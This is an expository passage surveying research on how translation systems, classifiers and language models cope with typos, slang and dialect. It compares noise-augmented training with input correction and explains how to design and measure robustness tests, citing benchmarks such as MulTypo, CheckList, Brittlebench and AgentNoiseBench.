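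Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters much more than the mixture of error types. This seems to contradict Belinkov and Bisk, who compared kinds of noise with almost nothing in common, but Náplava and colleagues imitated groups of writers who all make the same kinds of errors in different proportions. Together, the results suggest that training noise should include every kind of error users make, and that the exact proportions matter less.

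### Slang and new words

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on Reddit posts, where it made no measurable difference. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English-to-French translation and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. They call this result preliminary because they tried only a few kinds of noise.

Their explanation is that misspellings are a small part of what makes Reddit hard to translate. The posts have fairly few spelling errors but many new words, names, foreign terms, emoticons and unusual grammar. The non-standard spellings are often far from the standard ones. For example, French users write "catho" for "catholique", which takes five deletions, while the training program changed one letter per word.

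Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, studied the two problems separately. They altered Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, trained BERT further on the altered text and tested how often it correctly filled in a missing word. Some alterations changed the letters inside words, while others gave ordinary words new meanings, as slang does. The table shows accuracy by the number of training sentences. With no further training, BERT scored 58.8% on unaltered text.

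| Alteration | Example | None | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped consonants | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Shifted alphabet | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Changed prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Narrower word | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |

More data helped greatly with changed meanings but little with changed letters. Srivastava and Chiang attribute the difference to the tokenizer. A word with a new meaning is usually still made of tokens the model knows, so the model only has to learn to use them differently. But a new spelling splits one familiar token into several unrelated ones, and the model has to learn a separate mapping for each word.

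The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers split words into single letters without changing the spelling, accuracy kept rising, from 16.1% to 26.5% between the two largest training sets. Each score comes from a single run of a small, old model, and the alterations changed far more of the text than a typist's errors would. The study still helps explain the Reddit result. A model can't learn what "catho" means from random typos, but it could learn this from enough real Reddit text.

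### When noisy training text does harm

Training on errors can help, but developers still put a lot of effort into removing them, partly because much of the noise in web data is of a different kind. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, took a clean set of German sentences with English translations and added an equal amount of raw text from the web. The BLEU score of an older statistical system rose from 24.0 to 25.2, while that of the neural system fell from 27.2 to 17.3.

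The researchers checked 200 of the web pairs by hand and judged only 23% acceptable, though they did not count clumsy wording as an error. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, and in another 20% both were in the same language. Few of the problems involved spelling.

They then added each kind of fault to the clean data separately. The most harmful by far was German text copied in place of the English translation. Adding an amount equal to 5% of the clean data lowered the neural system's score from 27.2 to 17.6, and at 20% the system copied 60% of the test sentences instead of translating them. Adding as many sentences with randomly reordered German words as there were clean sentences lowered the score by only 1.7 points.

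In noise-augmented training, the model sees a damaged input *x′* with the correct answer *y*, so it learns to ignore the damage, but an untranslated sentence gives it a correct *x* with a wrong *y*, so it learns the wrong answer. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same contrast for language models. Wrong labels at a rate of 40% did the most damage, with an average loss of 21%, while typing errors in the training text mostly improved accuracy.

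In pretraining, every token is both an input and a target, so a model that reads "teh" on a web page learns both to interpret it and to write it. Filtering out noisy text keeps the model from learning to write the errors, but it also removes the practice in reading them. A developer can avoid this trade-off later, in instruction training, by putting errors in the prompts and keeping the answers clean.

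Developers can also try to make pretraining less sensitive to noisy text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes training a model on synthetic data before pretraining. One version lowered the final loss on both a clean and a naturally noisy portion of a web collection, and lowered it more on the noisy portion. The noise was mostly uninformative fragments of web pages, so the result does not show that the models handle misspelled prompts better.

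### Noise-augmented training in 2026

The same method works on current models, with smaller and less consistent gains. Tao and colleagues trained two embedding models from the same BERT model, using pairs of sentences that should get similar vectors. For one, they replaced half of the pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and a copy with wrong characters. This lowered the decay rate *k*, which measures how fast quality falls as more characters are wrong, from 8.4 to 6.2. With 10% of characters wrong, the model kept 59% of its clean score instead of 52%, but its clean score fell slightly. Training with a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise lowered *k* to 5.8.

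They also continued training several language models on noisy text. With 10% of characters wrong, the average divergence between the models' predictions on clean and noisy text fell from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with missing words reduced it by the same amount, although that noise contains no misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk, by contrast, found that training on one kind of noise helped only with that kind. One possible reason for the difference is that pretraining data already contains misspellings, so the model only needs to learn to rely less rigidly on exact spelling. Another is that part of the gain came from the extra training. The two averages also cover different numbers of models (nine and six), so they are not strictly comparable.

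Better agreement between predictions does not always mean more correct answers. Tao and colleagues added character errors to some inputs during instruction training of two Qwen2.5 models, then tested the models on sorting news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. The table shows how many points accuracy changed compared with ordinary instruction training on clean inputs.

| Model and task | Clean | 5% of characters wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% |
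|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, news | +1 | −3 | +2 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, reviews | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 | +5 |
| 7 billion parameters, news | −4 | −5 | −3 | −5 | +5 |
| 7 billion parameters, reviews | 0 | +1 | +5 | +6 | +19 |

Accuracy on clean text fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four cases, although Tao and colleagues describe it as preserved. The large gains appear when 30% of characters are wrong, a rate at which about 83% of five-letter words contain an error. At 5%, which is still far above the rate in ordinary typing, three of the four models did worse than those with ordinary training.

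The size of the training steps also matters. When the researchers retrained only the last four layers of finished models on noisy text to make them more robust, accuracy fell to almost zero. Steps a tenth of the size preserved accuracy on clean text but raised it on noisy film reviews by only 5 to 8 points.

Results are more encouraging when the training noise resembles the errors expected in use. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, trained a 322-million-parameter model to match Portuguese and English requests to a voice assistant with the right action. They corrupted half of the training requests with typos, swapped words, missing punctuation and capitals, or missing accents. The test combined all of these errors, with typos in 10% of words.

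Training on noisy text raised accuracy on noisy requests by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, without lowering accuracy on clean requests. In Portuguese, the model trained on clean text scored 96.4% on clean requests and 93.0% on noisy ones. Training on noise raised the noisy score to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss. The test used the same kinds of error as the training, so the gain could be smaller on other kinds of error.

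### How normalization works

Normalization leaves the model alone and changes the text. A classic approach treats the word on the page, *s*, as a possibly damaged copy of an intended word *w*, and chooses

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w\; P(w \mid \text{context})\; P(s \mid w)$$

The first factor is how well the word fits the sentence, and the second is how often someone who means *w* types *s*. Take "a letter form my bank". Suppose the context makes "from" 1,000 times as likely as "form", but people who mean "from" type "form" only once in 1,000 times. The two factors then cancel out, and the program has no reason to prefer either word. It should change a word only when the context gives stronger evidence than this, because people usually type the word they meant. A program that changes words too readily will damage correct ones, such as the surname "Teh".

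van der Goot, Plank and Nissim (2017), in *To Normalize, or Not to Normalize*, used a system that gathers possible replacements from three places: a spelling checker, a list of corrections seen in training, and words that appear in similar contexts in 760 million tweets. The last source finds slang that a spelling checker cannot, since "tomoroe" looks much more like "tomorrow" than "2moro" does. A classifier then ranks the candidates, including the original word, so the system can decide to change nothing.

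They measured the effect on part-of-speech tagging of tweets, with a tagger trained on 1,576 labelled tweets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Tweets as written | 82.2 |
| Normalized by the program | 84.1 |
| Normalized by people | 86.7 |
| As written, tagger started from vectors learned on raw tweets | 88.5 |
| Both the raw-tweet vectors and the program | 88.9 |

Word vectors learned from unlabelled tweets helped more than even perfect normalization by people. Such vectors place "comming" near "coming" because the two occur in the same contexts, and they also cover names and slang that have no standard form. On words that needed correcting, the normalization program still raised accuracy from 50.8% to 70.3%. It lowered accuracy by half a point on words that were already standard, because it sometimes changed them.

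### Spelling correction before translation

Belinkov and Bisk also tested whether a good spelling checker could solve the problem by itself. They ran their natural errors through Google's spelling checker, accepted the first suggestion for each error and gave the result to Google Translate.

| Language | Clean | Natural errors | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
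| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Correction regained 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech results slightly worse. Czech words have many endings, so the checker often offered a long list of possible forms, and the first one was frequently wrong. The right ending depends on the grammar of the whole sentence.

Náplava and colleagues compared noise-augmented training with a much stronger corrector, a neural system that rewrites whole sentences. Correction worked better for grammatical analysis and named-entity recognition, while training on noise worked better for translation. They attribute this to the amount of training data. The translation model had a very large training set and enough capacity to learn translation and error repair together. The other two tasks had small sets of labelled examples, from which a model would struggle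 to learn both the task and error repair, while a separate corrector brings in knowledge from its own training.

They confirmed the translation result on 2,223 real Czech sentences from users of a translation website, which people had also corrected by hand.

| System | BLEU, sentences as written | BLEU, sentences corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
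| Corrector, then clean-trained system | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Noise-augmented training recovered about half of the lost performance, and the corrector recovered about a tenth. The data-processing inequality gives a reason to expect this difference when the translation model is good, because a corrector is an extra stage that can lose information about the input but cannot add any. When it wrongly replaces a word, the translation model does not receive the original. A developer can avoid this by giving the translation model both the original and the corrected text.

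Language models can now correct noisy text too, but a general model doesn't always do it well. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (Wali and Nisioi, 2025) covers a language with about 80 million speakers, many of whom type without its special letters or put spaces in the wrong places. Writing "bashi" instead of "ba shi", for example, can change a sentence's meaning from "the food is not tasty" to "the food was bought on credit".

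No collection of corrected Hausa existed, so researchers made one by inserting errors into more than 400,000 clean sentences, at rates matched to the misspellings in Hausa tweets. They then trained several models to undo the errors and measured the results by word error rate, the number of word changes needed to reach the correct sentence divided by its length.

| Corrector | Word error rate |
|---|---|
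| None (text left as it was) | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.1, by instruction | 27.1% |
| M2M100, 418 million parameters, trained for the task | 7.9% |
| N-ATLaS, 8 billion parameters, trained for the task | 7.9% |

A small model trained for the task made far fewer errors than GPT-5.1, which had only instructions. This is partly because the trained models learned from the same kind of artificial errors that appeared in the test. A Hausa speaker who checked 500 of the best model's corrections judged 71.6% of them right. That is useful for a language with few other tools, but more than a quarter of the sentences still contained errors.

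### Whose standard the corrector uses

Normalization assumes that every non-standard word has one correct equivalent. Eisenstein questioned this in 2013 by asking "Whose norm are we targeting?" A program that expands "flvr" has to choose between the American "flavor" and the British "flavour". One widely used test collection changed "ain" to "ain't" rather than "isn't". Most English speakers know "ain't", but it never appears in the Penn Treebank, so even the corrected text contains a word that is new to a parser trained on that corpus.

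He also argued that normalization could change both too little and too much. The same collection allowed only one-for-one word replacements, so it left "imma" (for "I'm going to") unchanged, along with abbreviations such as "wtf" in the middle of a sentence. This restriction made the task look easier than it is, and the corrected tweets were hardly easier to parse than the originals. But changing "bro" to "brother" in Silverman's tweet would make the word ambiguous, since a brother could be a relative or a monk.

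These objections don't matter when a search engine corrects a query behind the scenes and still finds the right page. They do matter when a system judges the writer, as in grading or moderation, or writes in the user's name, because a correction that removes dialect or tone then changes what the person said. Medical messages are a borderline case, because in the tests described earlier, changing the tone altered the models' advice even when the symptoms stayed the same.

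### Choosing between the remedies

Both remedies can make clean messages slightly worse while helping with noisy ones, so the better choice depends on how many messages are noisy. If a remedy costs *c* points on clean messages and gains *g* points on noisy ones, it pays off when the noisy share of messages is greater than

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

The table applies this to the translation results above. BLEU scores do not average exactly, so the shares are approximate.

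| Remedy | Cost on clean text | Gain on noisy text | Noisy share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, noise-augmented training | 0.4 | 3.7 | 10% |
| Czech, separate corrector | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |
| French charCNN, mixture of noises | 5.6 | 14.4 | 28% |
| French charCNN, natural errors only | 13.8 | 18.6 | 43% |

If one message in eight contains an error, as the study of saved prompts suggested, only the first of these is worthwhile. The noisy French test text had errors in about 40% of its words, so the gains on ordinary messages would be smaller and the shares needed would be higher. Náplava and colleagues found that both remedies began to beat a model trained on clean text at fairly low error rates, at most about 5% of words and punctuation marks.

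Noise-augmented training suits developers who can train the model and have plenty of examples. The added errors should include deleted and inserted letters, at rates close to those at which users make them, and the training data should keep enough clean text to protect performance on clean input. The method needs no extra labels because the errors are added only to the questions.

Correcting the input is the better choice when the training set is small, or when the developer can only reach the model through a commercial service and can't retrain it. It also helps most when the model is least able to recover the intended text itself. Tao and colleagues expect the largest benefit in search systems that use embeddings. Large language models have less to gain, and a corrector weaker than the model it feeds may do more harm than good.

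Neither remedy can restore a mistyped digit when the rest of the message doesn't indicate the correct number, so the system can only ask the user. The results on tweets and Reddit suggest that to handle slang, dialect and new names, a system needs real examples from the people who use them. These examples don't need labels, since van der Goot and colleagues got their largest improvement from raw tweets, but a developer needs a great many of them and has to keep collecting as the language changes.

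## Testing a new method on noisy text

Researchers who introduce a new method often give the same reason for testing it on noisy text. Earlier systems learned from clean text and scored well on clean test sets, but lost accuracy on tweets, typing errors or transcripts. The new method's developers also worked with clean text, so its score on clean test sets does not show how well it will handle noise. Brom and Weigang describe clean training data as "in effect, combed" and say it does not prepare a model for real use.

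### What past failures justify

This argument justifies running the test but doesn't reliably predict the result. Older systems failed for particular reasons, such as vocabularies built from newspaper text, that may not apply to a new method. Published studies probably also overrepresent failures, because a system that breaks makes a more interesting paper than one that works. Some systems handle noise well. Typing errors lowered Llama 3.3 70B's arithmetic score by only about one point. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models that choose quickly from a fixed set of options, and removing capitals and punctuation changed only 0.9% of one model's decisions.

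The decision to test depends mostly on cost. Suppose a method fails on noisy text with probability *p*, the failure would cost *L*, and a test that would reveal it costs *c*. The test is worth running when

$$pL > c$$

For many methods, *c* is small. Brom and Weigang sent 19,000 clean and noisy requests to a commercial model for 31 US cents. At that price, a developer has reason to test even a method that will probably pass.

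Tao and colleagues argue that a developer can predict a model's robustness without testing it on noisy text, using its training objective and the way its tokenizer splits damaged words. Eight embedding models, pretrained in six different ways, responded differently to noise at first, but declined along a common curve after a short round of the same training. The prediction is most reliable for missing words, which affect most models similarly, and least reliable for wrong characters, so testing is most informative for typing errors.

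### Setting up the test

The noise should match the errors expected in use, such as transcription errors for a voice assistant, scanning errors for an archive, or typing errors for a chatbot. Most method papers use typing errors because a program can generate them, but often at rates far from those of ordinary typing. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which introduces a classifier for mental-health posts, describes corrupting 5% to 25% of characters. Even the lowest rate damages 23% of five-letter words, and the highest damages 76%. *KOMBO* (2026), on a new way to represent Korean characters, raises the typo rate from 0% to 40% in steps of 5. It also tests each kind of error separately, so a developer can see which kinds the method handles badly.

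The next choice is where in the prompt to add errors. Zhao and colleagues added them to the passages and questions but left the instructions clean, because errors in the instructions would also test whether the model understands the task. They also added errors to the worked examples, but kept the answers correct. The study of translation prompts added errors only to the instruction. The two designs measure different things, so their results are not comparable.

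Errors in a prompt can also spread into the answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) damaged the words in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Qwen 3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the errors into its code. For example, it wrote a variable as "numbe r", and the program would not run even though its logic was sound. The drop therefore reflects copied errors more than misunderstanding of the problems.

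The test is fair only if the noise doesn't change the right answer. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 compare 2,400 damaged questions with their originals, and it found five that a reader could no longer answer reliably. Some of these had lost a small word between two quantities or had damage to a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. But the resulting estimate that 99.8% of questions kept the same answer is probably too high, because the judges saw each damaged question beside its original, which makes the damaged version easier to read.

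A stricter check is to have people answer the noisy questions without seeing the originals, much as the SQuAD replication compared models with human readers. The model also needs a baseline, ideally an existing system of similar size, because a 5-point drop is hard to interpret without knowing whether the baseline drops by 2 points or 15.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

With accuracy *a* on *n* questions, the standard error is

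$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is 3 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. A 5-point drop between two separate samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

Giving the model the clean and noisy versions of the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Let *b* be the share of questions that the model answers correctly only in the clean version, and *d* the share that it answers correctly only in the noisy version. The drop is *b* − *d*, and its standard error is

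$$\sqrt{\frac{b+d-(b-d)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 questions right on clean text and 85 on noisy versions of the same questions, losing seven correct answers and gaining two. The standard error of the 5-point drop is 3.0 points, compared with 4.7 if the two scores came from different questions. The drop still falls short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the standard error is 0.9 points and the drop is well above this threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend paired comparison because it adds precision without extra questions.

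A different random seed damages different words, so running the test with several seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. But five noisy versions of 100 questions are not 500 independent questions, because a hard question tends to be hard in every version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, which raises a similar problem, so it resamples whole questions to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

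The same paper recommends a null test, which compares two runs that should not differ. For noisy text, that means running the clean questions twice. When Hu and colleagues did this, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong, so a test in which 8% of answers change after adding typos shows almost no effect from the typos.

### Measuring the loss

Different measures can rank the same two models differently. Suppose both take a test with four answer options per question.

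| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean text | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy on noisy text | 72% | 44% |
| Points lost | 8 | 6 |
| Relative drop | 10% | 12% |
| Share of advantage over guessing lost | 15% | 24% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 40% | 12% |

Model A loses more points, but its relative drop is smaller. Its wrong answers also increase by a larger proportion, from 20% to 28%, because it started with few. The best measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model for noisy input should look first at accuracy on noisy text, where Model A is far ahead. Someone studying whether a method improves robustness needs at least two of the other measures, and should be suspicious of a claim that holds on only one.

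Some effects of noise don't show up in accuracy. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which tests models that read text as images, reports both the relative drop in accuracy and how much typos lengthen the input. Longer input makes a model slower and more expensive even when it still answers correctly. The *flip rate*, the share of answers that change in either direction, can be measured without an answer key.

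### How the ACL 2026 typo generator works

Zhao and colleagues presented their typo generator, MulTypo, in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). MulTypo adds errors to a sentence in five steps.

1. It multiplies the typo rate by the number of words and rounds the result. A ten-word sentence at a rate of 10% gets one error.
2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter word. If every letter had the same small chance of error, it would be about 2.25 times as likely. The generator skips one-letter words, digits and many number words such as "three" and "hundred".
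3. It picks a position within the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the others evenly spaced in between. In a five-letter word, the last letter has a 33% chance of being chosen and the second 17%.
4. It picks an operation. Replacing, deleting and swapping letters each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting a letter has 15.25%. Replaced and inserted letters come from the neighbouring keys in the same row of that language's keyboard. Swaps happen only between letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
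5. It rejects an edit that changes nothing or undoes an earlier one, and tries another operation. After each error it halves the weight of that word, so that errors spread across the sentence.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive generator, which used the same four operations but did not use the keyboard layout. In English, people judged on average 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo scored significantly higher in 11 of the 12 languages, but in Arabic the naive generator scored slightly higher (6.6 against 6.0).

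MulTypo's output was rated more natural than the naive generator's, but these ratings do not show that it reproduces real typing. Raters still found a third of its English sentences unnatural, and a larger share at high typo rates. MulTypo imitates a physical keyboard, so it leaves out touchscreens and autocorrect, which can turn a typo into a correctly spelled wrong word.

### Three generators on one model

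The earlier comparison of MulTypo with Wikipedia misspellings, on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, also included the naive generator. The table shows scores on two tasks.

| Typo rate | Maths, naive | Maths, Wikipedia | Maths, MulTypo | Inference, naive | Inference, Wikipedia | Inference, MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
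| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |

At a 70% noise rate, the same model scores 12.0, 16.4 or 38.8 on the same mathematics problems, depending on the generator. A developer who tested only with naive noise would conclude that the model had almost stopped working, rather than that it had lost a good part of its ability, as MulTypo would suggest. On inference, scores from the three generators never differ by more than 4.4 points.

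Part of the gap on mathematics may arise because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. If the other two generators sometimes altered them, some of their questions became impossible to answer correctly. MulTypo also keeps the first letter of every word, which probably makes the misspelled words easier to recognise.

The paper describes MulTypo's effect as falling between those of the naive generator and the Wikipedia errors, but in its results, which cover five tasks at three rates, MulTypo was the mildest of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons. A method that passes a MulTypo test could therefore still fail on real misspellings. This risk is smaller at a 10% rate, but the model still scored 43.4 on multiple-choice exam questions with MulTypo and 37.8 with the Wikipedia errors. Testing with two generators takes little extra work and shows how much a conclusion depends on which one is used.

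### From CheckList to Brittlebench

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing that has strongly influenced current test suites. CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation, names or typos as rows and three types of test as columns. A *minimum functionality test* uses simple made-up examples with known answers. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. A *directional test* makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not raise its sentiment score.

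An invariance test is a good way to measure the effect of typos, and it needs no labelled data because it only counts changed predictions. In the CheckList paper, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one pair of neighbouring letters in airline tweets, turning "thanks" into "thakns". Commercial sentiment tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon changed their predictions in 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of cases. BERT was 91.1% accurate at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, but one swap changed 18.2% of its predictions. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) cites CheckList as evidence that models with accuracy above 90% can lack basic skills.

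Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised that October, applies 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks. Some, such as typos and stray spaces, are noise as defined here, while others reword the question or add context. The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Clean | Typos | Function words deleted | Runs of extra spaces |
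|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 60.9 |

The typos are severe, since each word has a 50% chance of receiving one. The main result, that average performance can fall by about 21%, matches the effect of putting quotation marks around the smallest Llama model's prompts, which few users would do. Romanou and colleagues also summarise each group of changes by the most harmful one. This exaggerates the typical loss, because the largest of several uncertain estimates is usually too large.

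Brittlebench also separates two reasons why a model's answers vary. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much answers to the same question change between versions. The *brittleness score* is the second term's share of the total. For example, suppose a model gets half of the questions right in every version and each of the others right in half of the versions. The first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so the score is 67%. Most of the open models scored about 50% and the commercial ones more than 25%. These scores depend on which changes the researchers included, and more aggressive changes would raise them.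 The researchers also ran each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs counts as brittleness.

The suite can test a technique as well as a model. *Chain-of-thought prompting* asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 clean questions and versions with typos, deleted function words or extra spaces. The noise reduced its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% when it answered directly, and from 93.02% to 90.64% with chain of thought. The technique narrowed the loss from 2.79 points to 2.38, a small but statistically significant change. The analysis left out questions where a program could not find an answer in the reply, so it would miss cases where noise caused a badly formatted answer.

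### Tool-using agents

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a booking database. *AgentNoiseBench* (February 2026) tests 24 models on customer-service, delivery and search tasks with two sources of noise. User noise means vague or contradictory requests, irrelevant details, changes of topic and questions beyond what the agent can know. Tool noise means failed calls and incomplete, wrong, misleading or redundant results. Neither includes typing errors.

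A language model writes the noise. The researchers tuned its instructions to harm a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model they tested and ran each task four times. For a stricter measure of success, they also checked every step, so that an agent could not be misled and still pass by luck. The table shows the share of tasks completed on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

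| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| GLM-4.6, with reasoning | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 56% | 50% | 31% |

Across all models and tasks, noise lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8%. The researchers tuned the noise to do harm, which makes it close to a worst case, so the figure does not estimate everyday losses. The comparison between user noise and tool noise is also uneven, because nothing ensures that the two are equally severe. Still, there is a good reason for tool noise to do more damage, since a model can often guess what a confused customer meant but not the contents of a database that failed to respond.

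Much of this noise doesn't fit the definition used for typos. When a tool returns a wrong result, an agent can't recover the right one from the text, though it may be able to call the tool again. A developer who wants to know how an agent handles misspelled requests needs to add a test for them.

### Simulated users

Benchmarks such as τ²-bench use a language model to play the customer, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic these simulated customers are. They had 451 people carry out the 165 tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark, and compared them with 31 simulators. The people and the simulators used the same agent.

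The index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores, which cover writing style, the amount of information per message, requests for clarification, reactions to the agent's mistakes, the agent's success rate and ratings of the conversation. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative, tended to give all their details at the start and rarely objected to errors, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

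These differences matter because of how tasks are scored. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that a τ-bench task succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the replies contain the required information. Success is much easier when the customer states every constraint clearly in the first message. The paper concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

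Simulated customers also write more cleanly than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulations of the same tasks, using a grammar checker to count errors. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made errors at a fifth to a third of the real users' rate. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, which came within 10% of the real rate when told only to act as a human user, and UserLM, which its developers had trained on real user messages. But a similar error rate does not show that the errors are of the same kind, and GPT-5.2 in that role wrote more than four times as many words per conversation as real users did. Benchmarks with simulated users therefore tend to test systems on text that is too clean, unless someone adds noise to the simulated messages or replays real ones.

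### Objections

Much test noise is far heavier than the errors people make. This is a reason to test at low noise rates, with natural errors where they exist, and to report the results at each rate separately. A failure at a 70% rate may show that a method depends on exact spelling, but it doesn't show that users will notice the problem.

A second complaint is that the effect is too small to matter in strong models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* partly supports this. With typos in 20% of characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its decisions, one with 4 billion changed 8.0% and one with 9 billion changed 6.0%. On descriptions of patients, even the smallest model changed at most 3% of its decisions, because the text gave several clues to the answer.

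Noise that barely lowers a model's average accuracy can still break a system that relies on the model's confidence. Brom and Weigang set a confidence threshold on clean requests so that 95% of the decisions above it would be correct. The threshold met this target on clean requests for every system they tested, but missed it on noisy ones. Yet for the commercial model Jev, typos and mixed noise lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have judged the noise harmless and let the system act without human review on decisions that were wrong more than 5% of the time.

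An apparent gain in robustness may only reflect higher accuracy on clean text, and this objection is the hardest to answer. For example, Claude lost less accuracy to noise with chain of thought, but it was also more accurate on clean text. Noise raised its share of wrong answers from 8.00% to 10.79% without chain of thought and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it. Noise multiplied the errors by about 1.35 in both cases, so by that measure chain of thought did not make Claude more robust.

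Chain of thought raised accuracy on noisy questions by 1.4 points, and users benefit from that whichever explanation is correct. The explanation matters when a developer assumes that the better model on clean text will also be better in use. Brom and Weigang trained a small model on clean requests until it beat Jev by 2.3 points in Portuguese and 1.2 in English. With noisy requests, the lead shrank to half a point at best, and under the heaviest noise in English, Jev was 2.7 points ahead.
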